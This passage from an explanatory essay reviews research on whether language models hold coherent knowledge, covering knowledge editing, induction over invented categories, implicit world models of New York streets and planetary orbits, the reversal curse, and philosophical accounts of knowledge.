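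A successful edit doesn't show that the model stored the fact where the researchers changed it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues measured how much restoring a layer recovered the answer, and how well an edit at that layer worked. The first measure barely predicted the second. An edit may work by overriding information from elsewhere, just as a patch can change an answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

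Roi Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, checked the consequences of about 5,000 edits. For example, if an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also treat him as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp, and facts that don't depend on his family should stay the same. The editing methods often failed to make the related changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best results.

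This comparison helps explain why an edit may fail to ripple. Suppose that an edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still gives France as its country. The model may not connect cities with countries, or it may have stored "Eiffel Tower, France" as a separate fact that the edit didn't touch. If the same model answers "Italy" when told in the prompt that the tower has moved to Rome, it can make the connection, so the failure comes from the edit or from how the model stored the facts. Gurnee and colleagues' experiment swapping France for China supports the same conclusion, since one change to the activations altered the capital, language and continent that the model gave.

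It also isn't always clear what an edit should change. Moving the tower to Rome should change its country, but should it also change who built it, or what the tallest structure in Paris is? *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase et al., 2024) argues that tests of editing need an account of how a rational believer would revise its beliefs. Without one, a benchmark may mark a reasonable answer as wrong.

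### Categories that no text states

A model should also be able to apply what it knows about a category to members that rarely appear in its training data. In *Latent Taxonomies* (October 2026), Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues studied how this ability develops during training. They invented eight entities and arranged them in a tree that splits in two at each level. Entities in the same category shared properties. The training texts described only each entity's properties, in sentences such as "bisder chubbles bragely", and never mentioned the categories.

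The researchers mixed these sentences into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They also gave one entity a property that the texts mentioned for no other. If a model has learned the categories, it should extend this property to the entity's closest relative, "ruper", more readily than it extends properties of more distant entities to ruper. To measure this, they calculated an induction advantage:

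log p(close relative's property | ruper) − average log p(distant entity's property | ruper)

If the model gives the first property a probability of 0.02 and each of the others 0.005, the advantage is log 4, or about 1.4.

The models did favor the close relative's property, but not when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text. The researchers recovered the whole tree from the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by grouping the entities by how similar their activations were, but this failed on the same model before it was trained on the texts. The match between the activations and the tree therefore reflects something the model learned, unlike the right angles that appeared even for nonsense categories.

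The preference was stronger in models that had been trained on more ordinary text beforehand and weaker in larger models. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorised the individual facts faster, which made grouping the entities less necessary. This fits their finding that larger models learned the facts sooner. A larger model can therefore be better at recalling facts about a kind but worse at extending them to another member of that kind.

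The categories were also hard to revise through training. After the researchers regrouped the same entities and trained the models on the new categories, the old preference faded, but the new one stayed weaker than in models that had never learned the old grouping. However, repeating sentences with a different grouping in the prompt was enough to make the models follow that grouping. When the researchers stopped training the models on the invented facts, the models gradually lost the preference.

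This experiment can't show whether the models relied on categories or on similarity, a problem Rodriguez and colleagues also faced with penguins and bees. Every member of an invented category shares more properties with its relatives than with anything else, so a model that judged only by similarity would behave the same way. The researchers also compared probabilities and didn't test whether the models would say that ruper has the property. They acknowledge that real categories are larger and messier and have exceptions, which they expect would weaken the effect.

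### Accurate predictions without a coherent map

A model can also answer nearly every ordinary question correctly without a consistent representation of the whole domain. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The next turns the models generated were almost always legal.

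Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models treated two routes alike once both had reached the same junction with the same destination. A model with a coherent map should do so, because the same turns are possible from there, but these models often didn't. When the researchers reconstructed the maps implied by the models' directions, they found streets that couldn't exist, some of them passing over others. The flaws also made detours harder to handle. When the researchers forced a detour at 1% of turns, a model trained on shortest routes completed only about two-thirds of its journeys, compared with almost all of them before.

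Vafa and other colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Then they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets and searched for the formula that best described its output. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The formulas they found looked nothing like this and varied with the sample of solar systems.

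However, accurate predictions of an orbit don't show that a model has learned a force law. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a model could likewise fit a curve to a planet's past positions and continue it. *From Kepler to Newton*, a reply by Ziming Liu and colleagues (2026), found that transformers learned such ellipses when the researchers treated positions as continuous quantities and added noise in training. When the models could see only the most recent positions, they could no longer fit a long curve, and representations of the Newtonian force appeared, so transformers can learn the law.

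The taxi results also depend on the training data. Models trained on random journeys had better maps than those trained on shortest routes, probably because random journeys include more unusual combinations of streets. Varied examples may also help models learn relations in text. If a country's capital appears in only one kind of sentence, training does little to connect it with anything else.

### How much failure can knowledge tolerate?

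People fail such tests too. Most find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite several studies in which people recalled lists less well in reverse. People's mental maps are also inconsistent. In 1978 the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe reported that people tend to place San Diego west of Reno, apparently because California is west of Nevada. San Diego is east of Reno, but people who make this mistake can still know something about American geography.

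Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as stark as the one they found in GPT-3. Someone who can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son will often recognise the answer, whereas GPT-3 gave the right name no more probability than a random one. But *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Zhengkai Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that models could answer reversed questions when the choices included the right name, provided that the name had come first in training. In those cases the fact was available to the model, but the model couldn't recall the name from the description.

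Philosophical accounts of knowledge differ in how many of these failures they allow. Under the strict definition Fierro and colleagues tested, a single failed reversal rules out knowledge. Austin's looser definition allows some failures, but it is hard to see how a model that could never reverse a fact would meet it, because the reverse is among a fact's most obvious consequences.

A reliabilist can treat recalling Tom Cruise's mother and recalling Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son as different processes. The first may be reliable even if the second isn't, so GPT-4 could know the fact when the question starts from Cruise. Davies's account similarly allows a model to have tacit knowledge of a rule from countries to capitals without one from capitals to countries. Such a model couldn't have a single state that explains its answers in both directions.

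A model that handles the reversed sentence in a prompt may well meet Evans's generality constraint, even if it can't recall the fact in that order. Brandom requires more. If a model says that Alice's husband is Bob but never concludes that Bob's wife is Alice, he could question whether it means "husband" at all. The models that Zhu and colleagues trained drew such conclusions when the order of the names allowed it, which partly answers that doubt.

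On Dennett's view, the pattern of failures matters more than their number. If an observer can predict a model's directions around New York by assuming it knows the city, but only until a road closes, the assumption is useful for ordinary journeys and misleading for detours. Adding "except when it has to leave the usual route" would improve the predictions, but the more such exceptions the observer needs, the less the claim of knowledge contributes to them.
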